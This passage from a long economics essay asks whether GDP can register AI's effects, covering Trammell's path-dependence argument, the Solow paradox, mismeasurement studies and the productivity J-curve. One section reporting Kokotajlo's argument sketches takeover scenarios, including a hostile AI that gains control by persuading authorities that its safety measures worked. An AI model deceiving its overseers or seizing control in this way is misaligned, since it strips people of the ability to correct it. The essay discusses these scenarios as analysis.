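Trammell thinks chained GDP has a deeper fault than any of these. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, begins with the conditions under which it works. Everyone must have the same preferences, and the preferences must be homothetic, which means that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are. One can then describe everyone's preferences with a single function U that doubles when all quantities double. Because prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, good i's share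 of spending is Uᵢxᵢ/U, where xᵢ is its quantity and Uᵢ the value of one more unit. The share-weighted average of the goods' growth rates gᵢ is therefore

Σ (Uᵢxᵢ/U)·gᵢ = growth of U.

Under these conditions, higher real consumption always means people are better off. The order of events doesn't matter either, because U depends only on what people consume now.

Real people differ in their tastes, and rich people spend a smaller share on food than poor people do. Either fact can make measured growth depend on the path an economy takes as well as on where it ends up. Suppose Ann buys only apples and Ben buys only bread. Ann has 80 percent of all income in the first decade, and Ben has 80 percent in the second. If apple output gradually doubles in the first decade and bread output in the second, chained growth is 2^0.8 × 2^0.8, or 3.0-fold. If bread doubles first and apples second, it is 2^0.2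 × 2^0.2, or 1.3-fold. In both cases, Ann ends up with twice as many apples and Ben with twice as much bread.

Specialists in price indices have known about this path dependence since at least the 1970s. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) describes three countries that start and finish in identical conditions, but whose statistical agencies measure growth ranging from 2 to 3.5 percent.

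In Trammell's main example, people at first consume only food, and its quantity grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1 percent a year. People can get only so much enjoyment from food in a day, so as food becomes abundant they spend a larger share of their money on music. GDP growth is an average of the two growth rates weighted by spending, so it falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, but GDP growth is lower.

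If music's share of spending rises steadily from zero to 60 percent over thirty years, food output grows 4.3-fold but real GDP grows only 3.1-fold. If the quartets then disband, real GDP falls further behind food output, because a good with a large share of spending is shrinking. People then have the same food they would have had if nobody had invented the quartet, but real GDP is at least 29 percent smaller than it would have been.

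This differs from the errors that statisticians usually worry about, which better data could in principle correct. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes one such correction, in which two MIT researchers used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues and estimate how much the quality of goods had improved. By their index, American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold on existing price indexes, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points a year. Surveys that ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product, such as those of the GDP-B project, could similarly account for new and free goods. Trammell accepts that such work would make GDP a perfect measure if preferences were common and homothetic. Since they aren't, path dependence would remain even with perfect data.

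### Countries, decades and possible futures

Trammell argues that GDP, despite this basic fault, ranks some things well and others badly. Countries with higher GDP can afford more of the goods that exist at the time, so they are nearly always better places to live. GDP also correctly ranks boom years above recession years and recent centuries above earlier ones. These correct rankings don't show that it would correctly rank two possible futures in which people invent different things.

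He illustrates the point with a list of potential goods, each growing more slowly than the one before. Food grows 5 percent a year, the next good 5/2 percent, the next 5/3 percent, and so on. If people invent the first n goods, growth eventually settles at 5/n percent. Futures with more inventions are better to live in but have lower growth. Within each future, richer countries still have higher GDP.

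Trammell points out that new goods don't have to grow slowly, and that semiconductors have grown much faster than musical performances. He gives two reasons why a future with more variety might still have lower growth. A fixed number of researchers spread over more products makes less progress on each. Producers also improve with practice, and they get little of it while a good is still expensive and rare. Both mechanisms are plausible, but he doesn't estimate their strength, and he declines to put probabilities on possible technologies. His claim that GDP ranks futures badly is therefore a judgement supported by examples.

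In February 2025 he had given a starker example, in which machines do all the work. An economy makes one good and produces 2 percent more of it each year. A new technology then automates everything and makes possible a second good that people never tire of. For fourteen years productive capacity grows 30 percent a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the new good, until the economy produces 67 times as much as before. Progress on the new good then stops, while output of the old one doubles every year. The old good makes up 1/67 of spending, so its 100 percent growth raises GDP by only 1.5 percent a year, less than before automation.

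One reader objected that this is just the Baumol effect. Trammell largely agreed, but pointed out that people who use the Baumol effect to argue against explosive growth usually assume that some work will always need humans, whereas no work does in his example.

The same reader's more serious objection was that the result comes from the shape of people's preferences and has little to do with AI. The reader argued that people might tire of existing goods at any time, so there is no special reason to expect it when automation arrives, and past growth should be a reasonable guide. Trammell replied that a technology able to automate everything would also let people make things they could never otherwise have made, which would greatly change what they buy. That seems right, but the new goods could as easily grow faster than average and push GDP up. Trammell said he would be surprised if the drag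 from new goods outweighed the boost from faster production.

The example is also of limited use for interpreting current statistics, because growth slows only after fourteen years at 30 percent, which would be obvious in the data. It shows that growth could be slow in a world that AI has already transformed, but it gives no reason to think that such a transformation is hidden behind the ordinary growth of the past few years.

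Another of Trammell's models comes closer to showing a transformation that GDP misses. In it, every good eventually becomes free, one after another, and people spend their money on those that are not yet free. He compares this to books. Anyone can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so readers spend their money on new books. If i is the time left until a good becomes free, its share of spending is −4i·ln(i) and its growth rate is −1/(i·ln(i)). Multiplying the two gives 4 for every good, so GDP growth stays constant even though each good's output grows ever faster until it is unlimited.

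In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) also finds that a constant number of new goods in each period can sustain steady measured growth without exponential increases in quantity, quality or variety. The blog post *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* makes a similar calculation and leaves open how much of the past century's growth arose this way.

In Trammell's model, however, GDP growth does depend on the speed of the whole process. The 4 is a rate per unit of time, so if that unit is a century, growth is 4 percent a year. If AI made goods pass through the sequence ten times as fast, growth would be 40 percent a year. GDP growth in this model would therefore clearly show an acceleration in invention, even though steady growth does not show how much has become free.

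Trammell's own forecast allows for very fast GDP growth. If robots can make everything, including more robots, then the growth rate is roughly the share of output that people reinvest multiplied by the number of robots that one robot can build in a year. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he takes this as a lower bound on how fast robots might eventually multiply. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, holds growth to at most ten times its current rate. Allowing also for slow growth in a fully automated world, he puts the chance that growth never exceeds that limit at about one half. His middle range for the peak growth rate under full automation is ten to a trillion times today's rate. He also grants that GDP growth might be a fair guide to how fast the world feels like it is changing.

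### An estimate of how far GDP has diverged from welfare

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure living standards without a price index at all. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from, for example, the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. It equals the value of a person's remaining life divided by the value of an extra dollar. So if people will pay much more to avoid a risk of death, either their lives have become better or a dollar means less to them. Interest rates help to separate the two, since they indicate how quickly the value of a dollar is falling. The formula is

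growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate.

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones use 6.0, 1 and 4.7 percent, which implies that well-being grew 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Their other main estimate is about fivefold. Conventional calculations, which put consumption growth into a fixed formula for well-being, give roughly a doubling.

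The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate used. With a rate four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, it implies that lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940, which is hard to believe. The baseline estimate also has well-being falling by 0.5 percent a year between 1980 and 2024, when personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread. The method is a reasonable way to look for gains that GDP leaves out, but it does not yet show that GDP has missed any particular technology.

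Trammell's argument undermines the common inference that steady GDP growth means life will stay much the same. A report by Open Philanthropy reasoned that strong grounds for expecting world growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. That is true if growth is part of the definition of transformative AI, but life in 2100 could still be very different from life now, because people could be buying mostly things that do not yet exist.

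### Whether AI could become decisive before GDP accelerates

Kokotajlo's objection to GDP concerns what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different AI capabilities and take different lengths of time. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why.

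Real GDP might miss a leap in AI if the new systems are too expensive for wide use. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could not do that, but it might be worth the money to a political faction as a secret strategist. Governments might also keep their best systems off the market during a cold war. A hostile AI might gain control just by persuading the authorities that the safety measures used on it had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid.

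He describes two futures in which economic growth is a misleading guide to how fast AI arrived. In one, years of profitable AI products alarm everyone and give plenty of warning, but companies deploy them so slowly that world growth later jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period at around 30 percent. This counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. In the other, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, and world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff under the same test, though people had almost no time to react.

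By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product. They could deploy one version widely in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. The main disagreement is probably over how long deployment takes. GDP should give some warning if it takes months, but the decisive systems could arrive first if it takes a decade.

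A commenter also disputed Kokotajlo's precedent of European colonialism, arguing that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing at about 0.14 percent a year. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. Scaled to the present, the commenter said, it was as if US output had doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, with the strangest events happening during the second doubling.

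Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, since growth would probably speed up there first. He also said the exchange had made him see the Industrial Revolution as weaker evidence for a gap between growth and the point of no return. He kept his main conclusion, and in a later review wrote that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which the point of no return arrives before growth speeds up.

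A longer version of the essay, Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, addresses the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to be dangerous, so growth should speed up somewhat first. He answers that noticeably faster growth might require AI to do something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then it could probably do enough to be dangerous. His argument depends on the 30 percent figure, which is a guess. If automating 5 percent of tasks were enough to speed up growth visibly, there would be more warning before AI became dangerous. He accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than world GDP.

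Regulation could also keep growth low while AI becomes more capable. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers the possibility that governments keep AI out of fields like housing and medicine, so that very capable AI tools exist for years without making everybody rich. Trammell thinks such rules would only delay growth, because once robots can do every job better than people, some jurisdiction will let them. But a delay would be enough for Kokotajlo's argument. A commenter under the post asked which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. Counts of workers by occupation would have shown this, even though GDP would not.

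## Computers, electricity and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book about American manufacturing for the New York Times and wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. It is the closest precedent for the current argument about AI, and we can now judge it with almost forty years of later data.

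Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998) reports that US labour productivity grew 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 and only 1.1 percent a year after that, while TFP growth fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent. The slowdown began when few offices had computers, so they can hardly have caused it. The puzzle was that heavy spending on them didn't end it. Information-processing equipment rose from 22 percent of business spending on equipment in 1977 to 34 percent in 1997, but productivity growth stayed low for most of that time. Triplett reviewed seven explanations, several of which have reappeared in arguments about AI.

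### Too few computers to matter

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, thought there was no real puzzle, because computers were too small a part of the economy to speed it up. They used growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of each input by its share of income and adds up the results. Computing equipment accounted for 0.9 percent of income in 1993, so a stock of computers growing 25 percent a year adds only about 0.2 percentage points to output growth.

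Their estimate for 1980 to 1992 was 0.21 points a year, out of total growth of 2.27 percent. Including software and the pay of people who worked with computers raised the contribution to 0.40 points for 1987 to 1993. When they assumed that computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, hardware still contributed only 0.3 or 0.4 points.

In the 1990s computers made up about 14 percent of business spending on equipment but only about 2 percent of the capital stock, because they quickly became obsolete. Something similar could happen with AI chips if firms have to replace them every few years.

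This explanation fits the 1980s well, though Triplett pointed out that it accounts for slow growth in output, not in TFP. Statisticians count a faster computer as more capital. If a firm buys one and the extra output is worth exactly what the firm paid, output per hour rises but TFP doesn't change.

### Output that statisticians measure badly

Zvi Griliches, a Harvard economist, attributed the paradox to measurement problems. In a 1994 lecture, reprinted as Griliches (1998), *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, he called agriculture, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities "measurable" and the other sectors, such as construction, trade, finance and government, "unmeasurable". The measurable sectors' share of output fell from 48.7 percent in 1947 to 30.9 percent in 1990. More than three-quarters of computer investment had gone into the unmeasurable sectors, so he concluded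 that its effects were probably real but mostly missing from the data. Cash machines, for example, saved bank customers time that the statistics did not count.

The figures for computers show how much measurement can matter. Until 1986 the national accounts treated computer prices as constant. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then introduced a quality-adjusted price index, which fell about 15 percent a year. Griliches reports that this change accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. The Bureau did not treat any other high-technology product the same way.

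Triplett thought bad measurement probably explained some of the slowdown, but not enough to account for it. Because a constant error can't produce a slowdown, bad measurement could explain it only if the errors grew after 1973, for which he saw little evidence, or if the badly measured sectors became a much larger part of the economy. By Griliches's figures, the measurable sectors' share of the economy fell by 9.4 percentage points between 1969 and 1990. Even if statisticians had consistently missed two percentage points of growth a year in all the other sectors, that shift would have lowered measured growth by only about 0.2 points. The slowdown was 1.8 points, and it was abrupt, while the shift towards services was gradual.

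Evidence from particular industries also went against Griliches. Better measures of what banks produce didn't show faster growth. A cash machine handled a transaction for about half the cost of a human teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals, in smaller amounts, so banks saved little. The economist Kevin Stiroh found that TFP growth fell in the industries that used computers most. These included makers of stone, clay and glass products, whose output isn't especially hard to measure.

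Triplett also doubted the impression that change was speeding up. The average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products in the second period, but the selection roughly quadrupled in the first and only doubled in the second. Even steady productivity growth requires a steadily rising number of new products, so a long list of them is poor evidence that growth has accelerated. The same caution applies to lists of impressive AI products.

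### Electric motors and rebuilt factories

The economic historian Paul David offered a more hopeful explanation in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to a summary of his history in History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. David's adoption figures, repeated in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, help to explain why. Around 1900, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Motors did not supply half of that power until the early 1920s, and David found no effect on manufacturing productivity before then.

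A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and the whole system ran even if only a few machines were in use. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then occupy a single floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. This layout usually required a new building, so owners of serviceable old factories had good reason to wait.

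*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper, sets out his parallel between 1879–81 and 1969–70, when the first memory chips and microprocessors appeared. By this parallel, 1990 was about as far into the computer age as 1900 was into the electrical age. Taken literally, it puts the productivity surge from computers around 2010. A surge did come, but it began in 1995 and was over by 2004.

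Triplett had doubted the analogy between computers and electricity because their prices fell at different times. The price of computing power fell by a factor of more than two thousand in its first 45 years, whereas electricity only began to get cheaper in its fourth decade. Mills beside rivers kept their water wheels because water power still cost less, so electricity spread first to new sites and new uses. Computers, by contrast, soon replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters. Firms had therefore computerised their most valuable calculations early, and each later use was worth less. Triplett had waited to use the computer as a student, but by 1998 the one on his desk sat idle until he needed it. If he was right, there was no particular reason to expect larger gains later.

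### The boom of 1995 to 2004

When Triplett published his paper in May 1998, productivity growth had already been rising for about three years. Triplett, a specialist with access to the best data, was still explaining why growth was slow, which suggests that a change in trend can take years to recognise. Later figures in Syverson (2016), *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, show that labour productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, compared with about 1.5 percent over the previous two decades.

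Much of the boom came from a few industries. Oliner and Sichel repeated their growth accounting in 2000 and attributed about two-thirds of a one-percentage-point acceleration in productivity growth to the use of information technology and the production of computers. The explanation for the 1980s therefore also fit the boom, since computers had been too small a part of the economy to add much to growth and had now become large enough to do so.

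*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) traces TFP growth to groups of industries. One group made computers, electronics and software. Another was wholesale and retail trade, where firms used information technology to reorganise distribution and reduce stock, waste and staff. In the industries with the least reliable output figures, such as construction, finance and many other services, TFP growth between 1987 and 2013 averaged about zero, compared with 2 percent a year elsewhere. The productivity boom still reached beyond computers and trade, since productivity growth slowed in about two-thirds of industries when it ended.

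A national boom can therefore happen without transforming most of the economy, but it seems to require fast growth in a large sector as well as in the new technology's own industry. Wholesale and retail trade, for example, made up about 16 percent of US output in 1990, by Griliches's figures. If AI sped up only programming, the result would resemble a boom confined to computer makers.

Byrne and colleagues also tested how much the Baumol effect mattered by recalculating TFP growth as if every industry had kept its 1987 weight. The result was within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the actual figures. Between 1987 and 2013, the badly measured industries' share of value added rose by about ten percentage points, and their TFP growth was two points lower than that of other industries. Even by 2013, this shift should have lowered overall TFP growth by only about 0.2 points a year, and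 shifts towards faster-growing industries within each group offset part of that. The growing weight of slow sectors can greatly reduce growth over a century, but it explains little of a speed-up or slowdown within a decade.

### The search for missing output

Labour productivity growth fell to 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. Smartphones, social networks and free online services spread during the same years, so some economists suspected that the slowdown was an illusion. Syverson calculated how much output the statistics would have had to miss to explain the slowdown. Productivity had grown 0.711 percent a quarter during the earlier boom and 0.330 percent afterwards. Over 43 quarters, the difference of 0.381 points compounds to 17.8 percent, or $3.2 trillion a year when applied to GDP. A more cautious version, which includes government and other sectors that the usual productivity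 figure leaves out, gives $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person. Byrne and colleagues put the loss at $3 trillion, or 24 percent of business output.

Several of Syverson's tests compare the missing output with what new technology could plausibly have added. He updated published estimates of what broadband internet is worth to its users, beyond what they pay, to 2015, and most came to less than $135 billion a year. The largest estimate counts the time people spend online. Syverson valued 10.8 hours of leisure per person per day at the average after-tax wage, which is generous, and got an extra $842 billion a year since 2004, less than a third of the missing output.

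He also looked at the industries that supply digital technology, including computer manufacturing, telecommunications, media and computer services. Their real value added grew 64 percent between 2004 and 2015. If the missing $2.7 trillion came from them, their output must have grown almost fivefold.

The slowdown appeared in all 30 rich countries that Syverson could compare except Spain. Its size was unrelated to how many households had broadband or how much of a country's output came from digital industries. If the statistics were missing growth from digital products, countries that used or made more of them should have shown a larger slowdown.

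Since 2004, total income in the US accounts had exceeded total output by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP. Such a gap could arise if firms were paying workers to make things that they then gave away, which would support the measurement explanation. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than from wages.

Byrne and colleagues approached the question from the supply side, correcting the errors they could find and checking whether these had become more important. They found that official statistics understated the annual fall in computer prices by 8 percentage points from 1995 to 2004 (19 percent, when 27 was more accurate) and by 12 points over the next decade (7 percent instead of 19).

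The correction nevertheless made the slowdown slightly worse. GDP counts only domestic production, and imports had risen from 50 to 90 percent of the market for computers. Suppose domestic computer production falls from 1 percent of output to 0.2 percent. Correcting an error of 8 points then adds 0.08 points of growth in the first period, while correcting an error of 12 points adds only 0.024 points in the second. Byrne and colleagues agreed that people value free services such as Google and Facebook, but this didn't change their conclusion. They treated the benefit as something people produce with their own time, which GDP has never included, like the pleasure of playing football with their children.

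Both papers accept that GDP misses some of what new technology does for people. They show that what it missed after 2004 was too small, or too similar to what it had missed before, to explain a slowdown of this size, which I think is convincing for the years they studied. The method will be harder to apply to AI because it depends on good price indexes. Byrne and colleagues warned that 68 percent of investment in information technology was already going into software and specialised equipment, whose prices are difficult to track.

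### A revolution that stayed small

In Jones's chart, information technology's share of US value added stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025, even as computers went from being used in a minority of offices to being carried by almost everyone. Jones attributes this to rapid price declines that outweighed the growth in quantity, as his weak-links argument predicts.

By the share formula, a share that stays roughly level while prices fall could mean that the elasticity of substitution is close to one. It could also mean that the elasticity is lower but people kept finding new uses for computers, which is closer to how Jones and Tonetti model automation. The chart is consistent with both explanations, but it does show that the size of a technology's own industry is a poor guide to its effect. Computers were still a small part of GDP during the fastest decade of productivity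 growth since the early 1970s. If an industry keeps 4 percent of the economy while its prices fall 10 percent a year relative to others, it adds about 0.4 points a year to growth, or 17 percent to total output over forty years.

### Whether AI will follow the same course

AI optimists often cite this history to explain weak productivity figures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox*, written when measured productivity growth had halved over a decade, argues that slow growth does not predict future growth. Electricity and the internal combustion engine needed factory redesigns, highways, new business processes and new skills before they raised productivity, and these took years or decades to develop. The computer boom supports at least the narrower claim that a long period of weak growth can precede a surge.

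In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Syverson wrote that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. An extra 1.5 points a year for ten years would make output about 16 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, far short of the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. No economy-wide productivity boom on record has come close to the extra 5 to 10 points a year that some enthusiasts predict. US productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, faster than the 1.5 percent of the 2010s but slower than during the computer boom. This pickup began when AI investment was still small.

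AI could depart from the pattern by spreading faster. Two decades after the first light bulbs, 97 percent of homes still had no electric lighting. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users little more than two years after its release, because AI reaches people through computers, phones and networks they already have. But access is only the first stage. Factory owners could buy electric motors in 1900, but the gains came only after they had new buildings. An office that uses AI to draft the same reports for the same meetings may likewise have to change how it works before it sees the gains.

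The larger difference is that AI might do some of the complementary work itself. Triplett observed that faster computers didn't help people type letters much faster, because the typist was the bottleneck, but AI can write the letter. It can also write the software that connects AI systems to a firm's records and help plan the reorganisation, which engineers and managers had to do without such help in the 1920s and the 1990s. Triplett's argument about declining value may also fail for AI, because newer systems can do work that earlier ones couldn't, whereas cheaper computing power did much the same thing as before.

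Some delays don't depend on how much office work AI can do. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which finished a desert race organised by the US military's research agency in 2005 but were still far from replacing human drivers more than twenty years later. Firms also need time to build unrecorded assets such as trained staff and redesigned processes. Building them can lower measured productivity at first (the productivity J-curve).

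People who expect a very fast transformation therefore can't use electricity's slow effect on productivity to explain missing gains for long. If AI removes the need for decades of reorganisation, its effects should appear in the statistics sooner than those of motors and computers did. Ten more years of ordinary growth would then be stronger evidence against large claims for AI than the 1980s were against large claims for computers.

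## Unrecorded investment and the productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a new technology usually also have to pay to train staff, rewrite procedures and move people into new roles, and they expect this spending to raise output for years. Most people would call it investment, but statisticians record most of it as a running cost. A firm can therefore look less productive than it is during a large reorganisation and more productive than it is afterwards.

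### Which intangible assets the accounts include

In the 2000s the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel divided intangible capital (lasting assets without physical form) into three groups, which the US national accounts cover very unevenly.

| Group | Counted as investment | Treated as a running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised information | Software, databases | |
| Innovative property | Research and development, mineral exploration, films, books and music | Industrial design, new financial products |
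| Economic competencies | | Brand building, staff training, reorganisation and process redesign |

American statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013. The 2025 international rulebook adds data to the list of assets but still leaves out training and reorganisation. A practical reason is that firms rarely sell a new way of working, so it has no market price, and nobody records how many hours managers spend devising it. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel assumed that a fifth of managers' pay was investment of this kind, which is little better than a guess. By their estimates, the US figures for 2003 left out as much as $800 billion of intangible investment, or about 7 percent of GDP.

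National accounting rules treat similar work differently. If ten employees spend a year writing software for their own firm, statisticians estimate its value from the cost of writing it and add that to output. If they instead spend the year working out how their colleagues should use the software, the accounts record only their wages. Syverson makes the same point in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, noting that an office building would count as output if those employees had built one.

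### How the J-curve arises

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) worked out how unrecorded investment distorts productivity figures when a general-purpose technology arrives. Such a technology is used in most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

In an invented example, a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces $100,000 of services a year. In year 1 the firm moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning the work around AI. In year 2 the ten go back to serving customers, and the redesign has made all 100 workers a little more productive.

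| Year | Sales ($m) | Value of redesign work ($m) | True output ($m) | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | | |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | +16.7% | +5% |

In year 1 measured output falls by 10 percent with the same number of workers. The firm is producing as much as before, but part of what it produces is a new way of working, which the accounts leave out. In year 2 measured output jumps by 16.7 percent, mostly because the ten workers return to jobs whose output the accounts record.

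Only part of the remaining 5 percent is greater efficiency, because some of it is a return on the $1 million spent on the redesign. If the redesign earns 15 percent a year, $150,000 of the extra $500,000 in sales is that return, and true TFP has risen by only 3.5 percent. The official method doesn't count the redesign as an asset, so it attributes the whole 16.7 percent to TFP.

For a whole economy the relationship is approximately

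measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − j·(g_J − g_K) + u·(g_U − g_K).

Here j is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and g_J is the growth rate of that investment. Unrecorded capital earns a share u of output, and its stock grows at g_U. The growth of recorded capital, g_K, appears because statisticians credit recorded capital with all the income that doesn't go to labour.

When a technology is new, firms increase their unrecorded investment quickly but have accumulated little unrecorded capital. The investment missing from measured output therefore matters more than the capital missing from measured inputs, and measured productivity growth is too low. If unrecorded investment is 2 percent of output and grows 30 percent a year while recorded capital grows 3 percent, leaving that investment out of output lowers measured growth by about half a percentage point. Later the investment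 levels off, but the unrecorded capital is large and still growing, so measured growth is too high. A graph of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

If everything grows at the same rate, both brackets are zero. A firm that always spends a tenth of its effort on training has correct growth figures, even though its output is understated every year. So a large amount of unrecorded investment cannot explain weak productivity growth unless that amount is rising quickly.

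The example also assumes the redesign was worth its cost. If it had been useless, the firm's true output in year 1 would have been $9 million, and the measured fall would have been correct.

### Estimating unrecorded assets from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe these assets directly, so they estimated them from companies' stock-market value. Suppose that among listed companies, each extra dollar of software goes with three extra dollars of market value. Investors have no reason to pay three dollars for software that any competitor could buy for one. The researchers would therefore attribute the other two dollars to the trained staff and redesigned processes that firms built around the software. For every dollar the country invests in software, they would then add two dollars of unrecorded investment to output, and they would add the accumulated unrecorded investment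 to the capital stock.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this to computer hardware and software and found that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. AI's contribution was small but growing in those years.

The method assumes that investors value companies correctly on average, and that the extra value comes from assets that cost money to build. But a company with few competitors can be worth far more than its equipment without having spent anything on training or reorganisation, and Syverson's own earlier work found unusually high profits in the US accounts from 1998 onwards. If some of the market value reflects market power, the method counts monopoly profits as hidden investment. It also assumes that unlisted firms resemble listed ones, and that each dollar of software comes with about as much unrecorded spending in one decade as in another.

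These assumptions are more worrying for AI than they were for computers, because so much of technology companies' current value depends on expectations. If investors are overvaluing firms that buy AI, the method would produce a large estimate of unrecorded AI assets and a deep J-curve. A fall in share prices would then erase the estimated assets, even if workers had kept the skills they gained in training.

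Even if we accept the 15.9 percent, it explains little of the productivity slowdown after 2004. A working version of the paper put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years, while labour productivity growth had fallen by 1.5 points. The gap was also widening before 2004, so correcting for it raises growth in the earlier period too and explains even less of the slowdown. Syverson also found that missing digital output was too small to explain the slowdown.

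### Factories that used AI before ChatGPT

The best direct test on AI so far comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories. The answers describe 2021, so they cover systems such as machine vision and predictive maintenance, not chatbots. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI that year.

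Plants that used more AI had higher value added, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for plant size and industry. Among about 28,500 plants with similar equipment, management practices and other digital technology, plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.3 percent lower TFP.

That comparison could mislead if the plants that chose AI already differed from the others. The researchers therefore looked for something that affected AI use but had no other influence on productivity, and chose whether a plant's manager listed a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to AI. Plants whose managers did not list it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations. By this method, using one standard deviation more AI lowered TFP by 44 percent.

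The 44 percent estimate implies that those plants were about 5 percent less productive than the others. It looks enormous because the method attributes that whole difference to their slightly greater use of AI. If something else about them accounted for two of those five points, the estimated loss would fall to about 30 percent. For instance, managers who complain of lacking AI expertise may run better plants than managers who have never considered the matter. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the answer didn't predict AI use. It didn't predict productivity there either, which is reassuring. They also apply the 44 percent only to the roughly 3 percent of plants where expertise determined whether they used AI. I would put more weight on the estimate's direction than its size.

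A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Between 2012, when the researchers assume no firm used AI, and 2017, firms lost about 2 percent of their productivity for each standard deviation of AI adoption. Over the four years from 2017 to 2021, the firms that had adopted more AI grew slightly faster than others. Per standard deviation, their employment grew about 0.8 percent more and their labour productivity about 0.3 percent more. At that pace, a 2 percent loss would take more than twenty years to recover. Among young firms, the gain in labour productivity was much larger, at about 2 percent. McElheran and colleagues warn that even the small later gains are probably overstated, because the figures leave out firms that closed.

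In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' model, the firm's output never falls, and better accounts would remove the dip. In the factories in the study, however, some of the loss was real, and no change in accounting would remove it. Plants that took up AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old also dropped practices that had served them well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that dropping these practices explains about half of the TFP loss at the older plants.

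Factories that did not use AI had about 40 percent higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm used it. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44 percent figure, and its size deserves the same caution. If knowledge spreads within firms, looking only at the plant that adopts AI understates the technology's benefits.

### Evidence from newer AI

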